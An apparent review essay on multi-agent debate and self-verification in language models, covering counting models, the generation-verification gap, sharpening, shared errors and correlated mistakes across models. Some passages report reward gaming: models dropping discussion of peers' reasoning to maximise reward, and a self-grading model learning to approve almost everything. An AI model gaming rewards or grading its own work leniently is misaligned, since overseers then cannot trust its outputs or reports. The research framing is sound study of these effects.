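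If some agents are better than others, the weaker ones gain from the exchange and the stronger ones lose. For example, if two agents with ten counts each have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, and both read both answers, their expected beliefs move to 0.767 and 0.433, and the average stays at 0.6. If the better agent instead starts with forty counts, which makes it surer of its view, its expected belief falls only to 0.790. The weaker agent's still rises to 0.433, so the average increases to 0.612. Exchange can therefore help if the better agents also change their beliefs less.

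Counting votes also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that its quality varies continuously, so debate could improve it without contradicting the theorem. Choi and colleagues had suggested extending the model to such tasks by counting similar texts as the same answer. They also tested debate on news summarization, where overlap with reference summaries barely changed from round to round, but they used only 30 articles.

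### The amendments of 2026

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting model but give confident answers more weight. Each agent reports its answer and its confidence, and its neighbours add that confidence to their counts instead of a full count. If right answers are given with more confidence on average, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round, which makes the belief a submartingale.

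For example, suppose right answers come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.5. An agent with counts (3, 2) starts with a belief of 0.600 in the right answer. If it reads three right answers and two wrong ones, its belief rises to 5.7/8.7, or 0.655. Averaged over all possible sets of five answers, its new belief is 0.651.

Language models are often overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs in two stages, first to report confidence accurately and then to use the confidence of others. In the second stage, the models stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and gave only a final answer, evidently because discussion was not the easiest way to earn rewards for accuracy and calibration. They resumed discussion after the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree".

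The trained debates beat a majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight test sets. Most gains were between a fraction of a point and four points. However, the vote gave every answer equal weight. A vote weighted by confidence could use the same extra information without any debate, so it would be the natural baseline for judging whether debate contributed anything.

Zhu and colleagues also change how the debate starts, by drawing ten answers and keeping five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right opening answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama3.1-8B. They prove that this selection improves the final result, assuming that debates with more distinct opening answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer. In this account, exchanging answers still neither helps nor hurts,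 and the whole improvement comes from a better starting point.

That assumption is doubtful even within the counting model. If six of ten answers are right and the other four are spread over several errors, selecting for variety keeps the errors and discards some of the right answers. An agent that counts answers would then have less confidence in the right one. Having a right answer among the opening answers helps only if the agents can recognise it. The experimental results were mixed. Debates that started from varied answers, with no special training, beat the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, but in ordinary debates the correlation between the variety of the opening answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

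Liu and colleagues add this ability to the model directly. After reading its peers, each agent examines the arguments and adds further counts of its own, a step they call private critique. Let $m$ be the number of counts the critique adds, and let $\delta$ be the number it puts on the right answer, on average, beyond the $mp$ that the agent's existing belief would put there. With neighbours as reliable as the agent, expected belief becomes

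$$p + \frac{\delta}{S + m + wn},$$

where $w$ is the weight the agent gives to each answer it reads. If $\delta$ is zero, this reduces to the martingale.

The agent with counts (3, 2) reads five answers, and its critique then adds five more counts, of which four go to the right answer on average. At its existing belief of 0.6, three would have, so $\delta$ is 1 and expected belief in the right answer rises by 1/15, to 0.667. Each round adds ten counts in total, so the same advantage adds only 1/25 in the next round and 1/35 in the one after. Total improvement grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while reading the same messages makes the agents' errors more alike.

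To increase $\delta$, Liu and colleagues had a model answer a problem several times, then showed it two of its own conflicting solutions and had it write a new answer. Training rewarded both the first attempts and the new answer for being right. They tested the trained models on four mathematics benchmarks, with five copies debating for one round, and compared them with models given ordinary training on the same problems.

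| Model | Training | Vote on opening answers | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | With debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | With debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

Debate training improved the opening votes too, but the last column shows only what the exchange added. Because debate training takes extra computation, Liu and colleagues stopped one run of Qwen3-4B early, so that it used less than the control, and debate still added 4.0 points to its vote. In the full run, wrong answers turned right 9.4% of the time, against 5.3% under ordinary training, and right answers turned wrong 2.2% of the time, against 3.3%. These gains over the opening vote are larger than Choi and colleagues'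 model allows.

Debate still failed in some cases after training. On MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, a round of debate lowered the trained Qwen3-4B's score by about a point. One problem was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. One copy of the model went on to find the coefficient of k, which was not part of the problem, and gave 2 as its final answer. More copies did the same in later rounds. Wrong responses initially ran to more than 7,000 tokens, about three times the length of right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their length swayed the group.

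Liu and colleagues could not measure $\delta$ directly, so they inferred it from how often answers changed for better or worse and from another model's ratings of the critiques. Their theory also takes $\delta$ as given, so it does not explain why a model that has just got a problem wrong would be able to recognise the right solution.

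## The view that checking an answer is easier than producing one

In Liu and colleagues' model, debate can beat a vote only if an agent that has just got a problem wrong can recognise a better solution when it reads one. One possible explanation is that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. In Sudoku, the solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Filling a hard grid can mean trying a digit, working out what follows from it and backtracking if that leads to a conflict. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

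*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one until one passes. The extra work of producing an answer is then the work of searching for it. If the check is only a rough judgement of quality, as it would be for an essay, using it to choose among candidates raises the average quality but doesn't guarantee a good result.

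### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the gap by how much a model's checks improve its answers. A model writes many answers to each question and scores them. The researchers discard the low scorers and compare the accuracy of the remaining answers with that of the full set. If $J(f)$ is the accuracy of a generator $f$, and $f_g$ is the same generator after a checker $g$ has filtered its answers, then

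$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

Suppose the generator is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The accepted answers are then right with probability

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, this is 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82, so the gap is 22 points. The gap is positive whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

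A checker can help even if it is less accurate than the generator. Take a generator that is right 90% of the time and a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Only 78% of the checker's verdicts are correct, but 94.7% of the answers it accepts are right. A checker that accepted everything would give correct verdicts 90% of the time but would not improve the answers. For this reason Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, also judge checkers by the improvement from filtering, which they call verifier gain, rather than by the accuracy of their verdicts.

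The rates $a$ and $b$ also help to explain the keep rate and the repair rate. Suppose a model keeps each answer it accepts and replaces each one it rejects with a fresh attempt. Its keep rate is $a + (1-a)p$, its repair rate is $(1-b)p$, and its accuracy rises by

$$p(1-p)(a-b).$$

In the first example, the keep rate is 0.96, the repair rate is 0.42, and accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.744. The gain is zero on questions that the model always or never gets right, however good its checks are.

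### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues' theory of sharpening describes how a model could use such a gap without outside information. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. A self-reward, $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$, is a score for the response that comes from the model alone. It could be the model's verdict when someone asks it to grade the response, or simply the probability that the model gives to the response. Sharpening moves probability towards high scorers, until the model returns approximately

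$$\arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x),$$

the response with the highest self-reward.

Huang and colleagues use the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ as the self-reward in their proofs, so the target is the model's most likely response. A model can miss this response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each full response has a probability of 0.2. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with A and therefore misses the most likely response. It is guaranteed to find that response only if the response has a probability above one half.

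Best-of-N sampling is a more reliable method. It draws $N$ full responses and returns the one with the highest self-reward. If the likeliest response has probability $q$, the chance that it never turns up in $N$ draws is $(1-q)^N$, which is at most $e^{-qN}$. To keep the chance of failure below $\rho$, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\rho)}{q}$$

responses. For a 95% chance of success, that means 9 draws if $q$ is 0.36, 60 if it is 0.05, and about 3,000 if it is 0.001.

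The method is therefore practical only if the model already gives the target response a reasonable probability, a requirement known as coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it over a set of prompts with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the likeliest response to $x$. A low value means good coverage. If the likeliest response has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, the coefficient is 51, nearly all of it due to the harder half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that actively explores unlikely responses can escape the limit, but only for models with a suitably simple structure.

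Training can spare the model from repeating this search for every question. One option is to fine-tune the model on its own best-of-N winners. Another is reinforcement learning that rewards a high self-reward and penalises departures from the original model, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)/\beta}.$$

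If the self-reward is the log-probability and $\beta$ is 1, this squares the original probabilities and rescales them. Two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up at 0.69 and 0.31.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the prompt and the weights already determine which response is likeliest, and the search only finds it. But the theorems guarantee only that the response is likely under the model. If the model assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer, sharpening will make that answer even more likely.

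Huang and colleagues tested how often likely responses are correct, using small open models and GPT-3.5. Returning the most likely of 50 sampled responses was more accurate than returning a random one for every pairing of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding too. The benefit usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples. But with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, more samples could make the results worse, because the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on its own most likely responses improved accuracy over greedy decoding by about 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K. Both figures come from the best point during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

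These experiments don't separate this explanation from the one based on voting. Majority voting is itself a form of sharpening, in which a response's self-reward is the total probability of all responses that reach the same final answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, voting generally gained more than choosing the likeliest response, but they did not test a model that grades its own answers. Song and colleagues and Lu and colleagues did, but they compared filtered answers only with unfiltered ones. Filtering would have to beat a majority vote on the same set of answers to show that a model's judgement adds something beyond a count of its answers.

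### What the complexity argument assumes

Huang and colleagues suggest that computational complexity may explain the gap. A program can score a given response quickly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But they prove that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, even for a simple kind of model. In their construction, the early tokens are coin flips, and the probabilities of the last two depend on a weighted sum over pairs of earlier ones. Finding the most likely response therefore requires finding the coin flips that maximise this sum, which is a hard optimisation problem.

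NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm is impossible only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved.

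Work on language models sometimes overlooks that P ≠ NP is unproven. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, describe producing a solution as provably harder than checking one for many problems, and cite the classic work on P and NP. Lu and colleagues write that Sudoku and 3-SAT take exponential time to solve. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Anyone can check a proposed choice quickly, but trying every choice takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis, which is also unproven, says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c$ above zero.

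OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm as on the order of $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. That running time still grows much faster than any polynomial, so the result leaves P versus NP open.

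It also does not make real instances faster to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the standard method that practical 3-SAT solvers use.

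Worst-case hardness is a poor explanation for gains on school mathematics, where the problems are small and models often find the answer within a few attempts. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a more suitable argument, which treats a solution as a chain of deductions from the problem to the answer. The writer has to find a whole chain that holds together, while a checker only has to examine each deduction. The checker's advantage doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, but it does require the model to tell sound deductions from faulty ones.

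### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from models that had not yet been trained as assistants. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering, while medium and large ones gained if they reasoned before giving a verdict. When the models graded answers out of ten, the relative gap (the gain as a share of the possible improvement) grew with the computation used in the model's original training, but the absolute gap did not. Song and colleagues reported results at the cut-off scores that worked best, so gaps of a point or two may be overstated.

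They also tried two tasks chosen to test the theory, trivia questions and 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The table shows percentages for three Qwen-2 models, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

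Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's Sudoku accuracy, to about 26%. The smaller models gained nothing, even though their prompts included instructions for checking a grid. Filtering helps only if the model can carry out the check, however easy the check is. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data contained plenty of mathematical checking but little checking of Sudoku grids.

Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT than on tests of knowledge. They saw smaller gains on matrix multiplication, which they say has no comparable shortcut for checking. However, one can test whether $C = AB$ by picking a random vector $x$ and comparing $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices again. If the models simply redid the multiplication, they did not benefit from this faster check.

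Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that language models were better at writing test oracles (code that decides whether a program's output is right) than at telling which oracles were correct. It also notes that writing the standard for judging answers itself requires generation, so a checker that must first list every acceptable answer loses its usual advantage.

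Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise some facts more easily than they can state them, but show no such gap for others. Any gap is unexpected, because recognising the right date seems to need the same memory as recalling it. They trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. At first the models could neither state nor recognise a fact. They then learned to recognise it before they could state it. With enough exposure, most models could do both, and the gap closed. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the ability to state a fact faded faster than the ability to recognise it.

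GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same three stages on real data. Asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a planted wrong one 88% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would answer half of the yes-or-no questions correctly but would almost never produce the right score. The filtering formula gives a fairer comparison. If GPT-5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as often as the planted ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

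But a model already finds its own wrong guesses plausible, so it should find them harder to reject. Song and colleagues found almost no gain on trivia from filtering each model's own guesses, and their use of those guesses may partly explain why their result differs from Davidson and colleagues'. In another test, Davidson and colleagues found that the models were worse at rejecting a song for a given chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later. When they retrained the small models on a changed fact, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct, so they would not catch the outdated answer by checking it.

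### When the check repeats the error

A check is much less useful if the model makes the same mistake in checking as it did in answering. The model described earlier answers correctly 60% of the time and accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of its wrong answers came from false beliefs that also made it accept those answers when checking, it would accept 65% of wrong answers overall, and the gain from filtering would fall from 22 percentage points to 7.5. If all of its wrong answers came from such beliefs, filtering would lower its accuracy from 60% to 57%.

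*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. General leniency could have explained this, so the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

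Even when the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Medical images are an unfavourable test, as Jin and colleagues found false acceptance 22 to 34 points lower on general images. Checking which side of a scan shows a lesion also has no obvious shortcut, since the checker has to look for the lesion just as the model did when it first answered.

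Shared errors can do more damage in training. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) proves that a system should improve on average if its answers and its checks are both reliable enough. If the training steps are small enough, a better checker can secure this improvement even when the answers stay just as noisy. A model that checks itself may not be able to improve this way because its checks inherit the noise in its answers, which the paper offers as one reason simple self-correction stalls. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes another danger when the same weights write and grade answers. The model can earn more reward either by writing better answers or by grading more leniently, and ordinary training doesn't inherently favor better answers, so the model may end up approving almost everything.

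One reply to this objection, from *VeriHarness* (2026), is that a model can check its work under better conditions than it had when writing. When several attempts at the same problem disagree, the model can look for errors where they differ and focus on one disputed claim. *VeriHarness* also lists targeted look-ups and checking procedures written by people, but these bring in outside information, so they don't show that a model can catch its errors unaided.

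Song and colleagues' results suggest that different ways of asking a model to check answers miss partly different errors. When the 72B version of Qwen-2 checked answers in three ways, each method alone gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.7.

Jin and colleagues also tried to make checking an answer easier than producing one. Their method has the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement into a neutral question about the image. If one answer places a lesion on the left and the other on the right, the question would be which side it is on. A fresh copy of the model answers this question without seeing either earlier answer, and the method keeps the first answer only if the new observation supports it. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best alternative that judged without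 seeing the first answer. In a preliminary test, the approach caught 24% of wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of correctly accepted ones. The method needs the second answer to differ from the first, so it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

Training can also make a model a better checker. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model first criticises solutions with access to the correct one, then learns to give similar criticism without it. The resulting checker improved revision in mathematics and science. Because its training used correct solutions, what it learned came partly from outside the model.

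A different model may also catch errors that the first model misses. Across 21 models with assistant or reasoning training, Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked itself, larger ones when it checked others in its family, and the largest when it checked models from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own. For the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, self-checking added almost nothing, perhaps because they had already used their ability to check while writing the solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, though such phrases don't prove that a real check took place.

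Lu and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the benefit of using a checker from a different model family. A strong model that checks itself sees only its own answers, whose errors are few and subtle. When it checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose errors are more common and easier to spot. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrinks as the generator gets stronger, even if the checker stays the same. Jin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found that each model is more likely to miss its own errors.

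## The view that other models supply missing information and make different errors

If a model tends to miss its own errors, a different model may catch them. On this view, challenge helps when the challenger has information that the first model lacks, or gets different questions wrong. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty and gives that date nine times out of ten. A vote among a hundred copies will return the wrong date, because voting averages out random errors and this error is systematic. A model that learned the right date could correct the error in one message, provided the first model or a judge can identify which date is correct.

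How much a second model can help depends on how much its errors overlap with the first model's. If two models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4%, so at least one is right on the other 96%. If they fail on the same questions, the second model adds no correct answers.

Khan and colleagues distinguish debates in which the debaters are more capable or better informed than the judge from symmetric debates, in which the debaters and judge are the same model with the same information. They report that symmetric debate worked poorly for improving the answers of the models of the time, as this view would predict.

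### How much knowledge there is to share

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, turns the claim into geometry. Each possible output is a point in a space of many dimensions, and each model can reach only part of that space. The standard for a good output is an arrow of length one. A model's best score, $K$, is the length of the part of the arrow that lies within its reach. Let $\eta$ be the length of the part that only the other model can reach. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the pooled score is $\sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2}$, and the advantage of debate over the better model alone is

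$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K.$$

With $K = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the advantage is 0.006. With $\eta = 0.4$ it is 0.094, so four times the private knowledge gives about fifteen times the advantage. Pairing models that differ only slightly therefore gains little, and if both models can reach the same outputs, $\eta$ and the advantage are zero.

Young distinguishes cases where one debater already has the better answer from cases where the answer requires information from both. For example, one model might have a patient's allergy history and the other might have information on which drugs trigger the allergy. Young proves that debaters whose objectives put too much weight on winning may fail to combine their information.

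The formula measures the potential gain from debate, since it assumes that debate pools all the information the two models have. It also assumes that each model produces the best output its information allows. Real models often don't, so copies of the same model can still improve one another's outputs by doing more computation.

### Why copies settle on the majority answer

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) explains what goes wrong when the participants are too alike. In its framework, a model first infers a latent concept, a hidden idea that would explain the question, and then answers from that concept. One example is the question of whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*. The true concept is the scene in which soldiers hear a letter that Lincoln wrote, while a false one might be that a screenwriter invented the letter.

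Let $x$ be the question, $\theta$ a concept, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the answers from the previous round. The probability that an agent now writes answer $z$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Without the final product, the formula describes how the agent would answer alone, weighing each concept by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the question. The final product, which Estornell and Liu call the skew, multiplies each concept's weight by the probability that the concept would have led to the answers the agent has just read.

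Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, and that after reading it, a model gives the true concept a weight of 0.4 and the false one 0.6. Suppose also that the true concept leads to yes 80% of the time and the false one leads to no 80% of the time. The model then answers yes with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.44. Among 25 copies, we would expect 11 to answer yes and 14 to answer no.

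Each "no" that a copy reads multiplies the odds of the false concept by four, and each "yes" divides them by four. With three more noes than yeses, the odds rise by a factor of 64, from 1.5 to 96. Each copy now puts nearly all its weight on the false concept and says yes only about 21% of the time. In the next round the copies read about 5 yeses and 20 noes, which raises the odds of the false concept even further.

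Under Estornell and Liu's general theorem, the probability that a round of debate changes identical agents' most likely concept approaches zero as the number of agents grows. Their printed proof shows only that all the agents settle on one concept within a round. The concept then persists because a large sample of answers generated from one concept fits that concept better than any other.

If the model had started with a weight of 0.6 on the true concept, the same process would have raised each copy's accuracy from 56% to about 79%. Debate among copies strengthens the model's initial leaning, so it returns the same answer as a vote. This differs from Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which an agent's expected accuracy doesn't change, but in both accounts the exchange gives the group nothing beyond its opening majority. The agents become overconfident because the formula treats 25 answers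 as 25 separate pieces of evidence, although every copy got its leaning from the same training.

Similar answers cause problems even when the models differ. An agent with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the truth will switch to the wrong answer after reading four more wrong answers than right ones, because each answer changes the odds by a factor of four, and four of them change the odds by a factor of 256. In the limit of many repeated answers, the question no longer affects the agent's answer. When Estornell and Liu showed models 11 answers and varied how many agreed, the models were more likely to repeat an answer the more often it appeared.

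Estornell and Liu also prove that the more agents share the same misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. A model has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that arise from a true concept, it rates some false concept as a better explanation than the true one. Estornell and Liu doubt that adding other models would help much, because different models learn from largely the same data.

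### Changing which answers the agents read

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the messages passed between rounds. Diversity pruning keeps only the answers that differ most from one another. If it cut the 25 answers above to two yeses and three noes, the odds of the false concept would rise by a factor of 4 instead of 64. Quality pruning keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question. Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in an answer, refute them and rewrite the answer with as few changes as possible.

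Nobody can observe latent concepts, so the pruning steps compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These comparisons work badly for arithmetic, where right and wrong calculations have similar embeddings. Relevance to the question is also a weak sign of truth, since a confident wrong answer can be as relevant as a right one. Diversity pruning can discard right answers, as can Zhu and colleagues' selection of varied opening answers. The theorem supporting diversity pruning covers only debates where at least half the agents share a misconception.

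The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ten rounds of debate among six agents. In each cell, the left figure is for ordinary debate and the right figure is for debate with all three changes.

| Agents | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GPT-3.5 | 84 / 85 | 74 / 79 | 63 / 69 | 88 / 93 |
| 6 Llama-3 | 78 / 78 | 70 / 75 | 55 / 55 | 33 / 48 |
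| 6 Mistral | 82 / 85 | 65 / 66 | 51 / 53 | 19 / 18 |
| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Llama-3 | 82 / 84 | 73 / 78 | 56 / 62 | 76 / 82 |
| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Mistral | 83 / 87 | 69 / 72 | 52 / 56 | 56 / 68 |
| 3 Llama-3, 3 Mistral | 80 / 80 | 69 / 74 | 49 / 53 | 22 / 23 |

The changes usually helped, but this doesn't show that diversity was responsible, because refutation relies on a model's ability to find errors. Estornell and Liu also found that some of the changes did harm when used alone.

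The results for mixed groups are harder for this view to explain. In ordinary debate, no mixed group beat six copies of its better model on any of the four tests. With the changes, only GPT-3.5 with Mistral did, and only on BoolQ. Apart from that case, any benefit from different knowledge didn't outweigh the harm of including a weaker model. But replacing three strong agents with weaker ones also lowers the group's average ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing different models. A fair test would mix models of equal accuracy.

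The largest gain in the experiment also came from copies of a single model. GPT-3.5 answered 53% of the arithmetic problems correctly on its own and 88% after debating with itself, with no other model to supply information it lacked.

Estornell and Liu found that, on every test except arithmetic, ordinary debate produced smaller gains when the opening answers were more alike. This fits their theory, but answers are also likely to be alike on easy questions, where most of them are right and debate has few errors to fix.

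### What a perfect judge could gain from two models

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues estimated how much different models could help one another. They used a benchmark that asks whether a response written by GPT-4 contains an error. Two models each answer yes or no, and an imaginary judge, or oracle, picks the correct answer unless both models are wrong.

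Suppose that on 100 responses one model makes 30 errors, the other makes 40, and 18 of these are shared. The oracle, which errs only when both models do, makes 18 errors, 40% fewer than the better model. Across six models and three tasks, Chen and colleagues found reductions of 18% to 77%, and the larger ones tended to come from pairing models from different companies.

The oracle in this calculation uses the answer key to choose between two models' opening answers, without any debate. A real judge would have to work out which answer was right, so the result is an upper limit on what choosing between the answers can achieve. Debate could exceed that limit only if two models that both started wrong corrected each other, as some copies of the same model did in Du and colleagues' experiments.

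The ceiling is also a poor measure of what the second model knows. A coin flip in place of the second model would be right on half of the better model's errors, so the oracle would cut them by 50%. An opponent that contradicted every answer would let the oracle cut them to zero. At 18%, the second model was right on far fewer of the better model's errors than a coin flip would have been. Chen and colleagues conclude that different models tend not to make the same mistakes, but the low end of their range is evidence against this.

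The same problem affects larger groups. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one was right. A majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. If the questions have four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is weak support for the paper's description of the group as knowing the answers collectively. A more telling result is that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

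How much models differ is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to what they can gain together. Similarly, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that in earlier research on older kinds of machine-learning ensembles, measures of diversity did not prove generally useful for building better ones.

Actual debates captured little of the potential gain. Chen and colleagues tried three pairs drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, and scored them with a measure that gives extra weight to finding every error. Consensus debate beat both models in one pair. In the other two pairs, it did no better than the stronger model, because that model gave up correct judgements to reach agreement. Competitive debate scored far below the stronger model in every pair. They blame the incentives in both procedures. Their own procedure, which asks debaters to supply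 missing evidence and concede good points, scored highest for two pairs and matched the stronger model for the third.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' published answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among the 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. When two models give the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to debate.

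Models agreed more in their errors when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with only 2.2 points for a shared developer.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared misconceptions. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so even models with unrelated training would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would. Strong models would also be marked wrong together on any question with a mistake in its answer key, and because they miss fewer questions, these make up a larger share of their errors than of weaker models' errors.

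Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A basic measure of similarity therefore compares the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

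$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each option. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate than the small one on a multiple-choice version of the test. Replacing a model's self-assessment with another model's judgment therefore removes only part of the bias.

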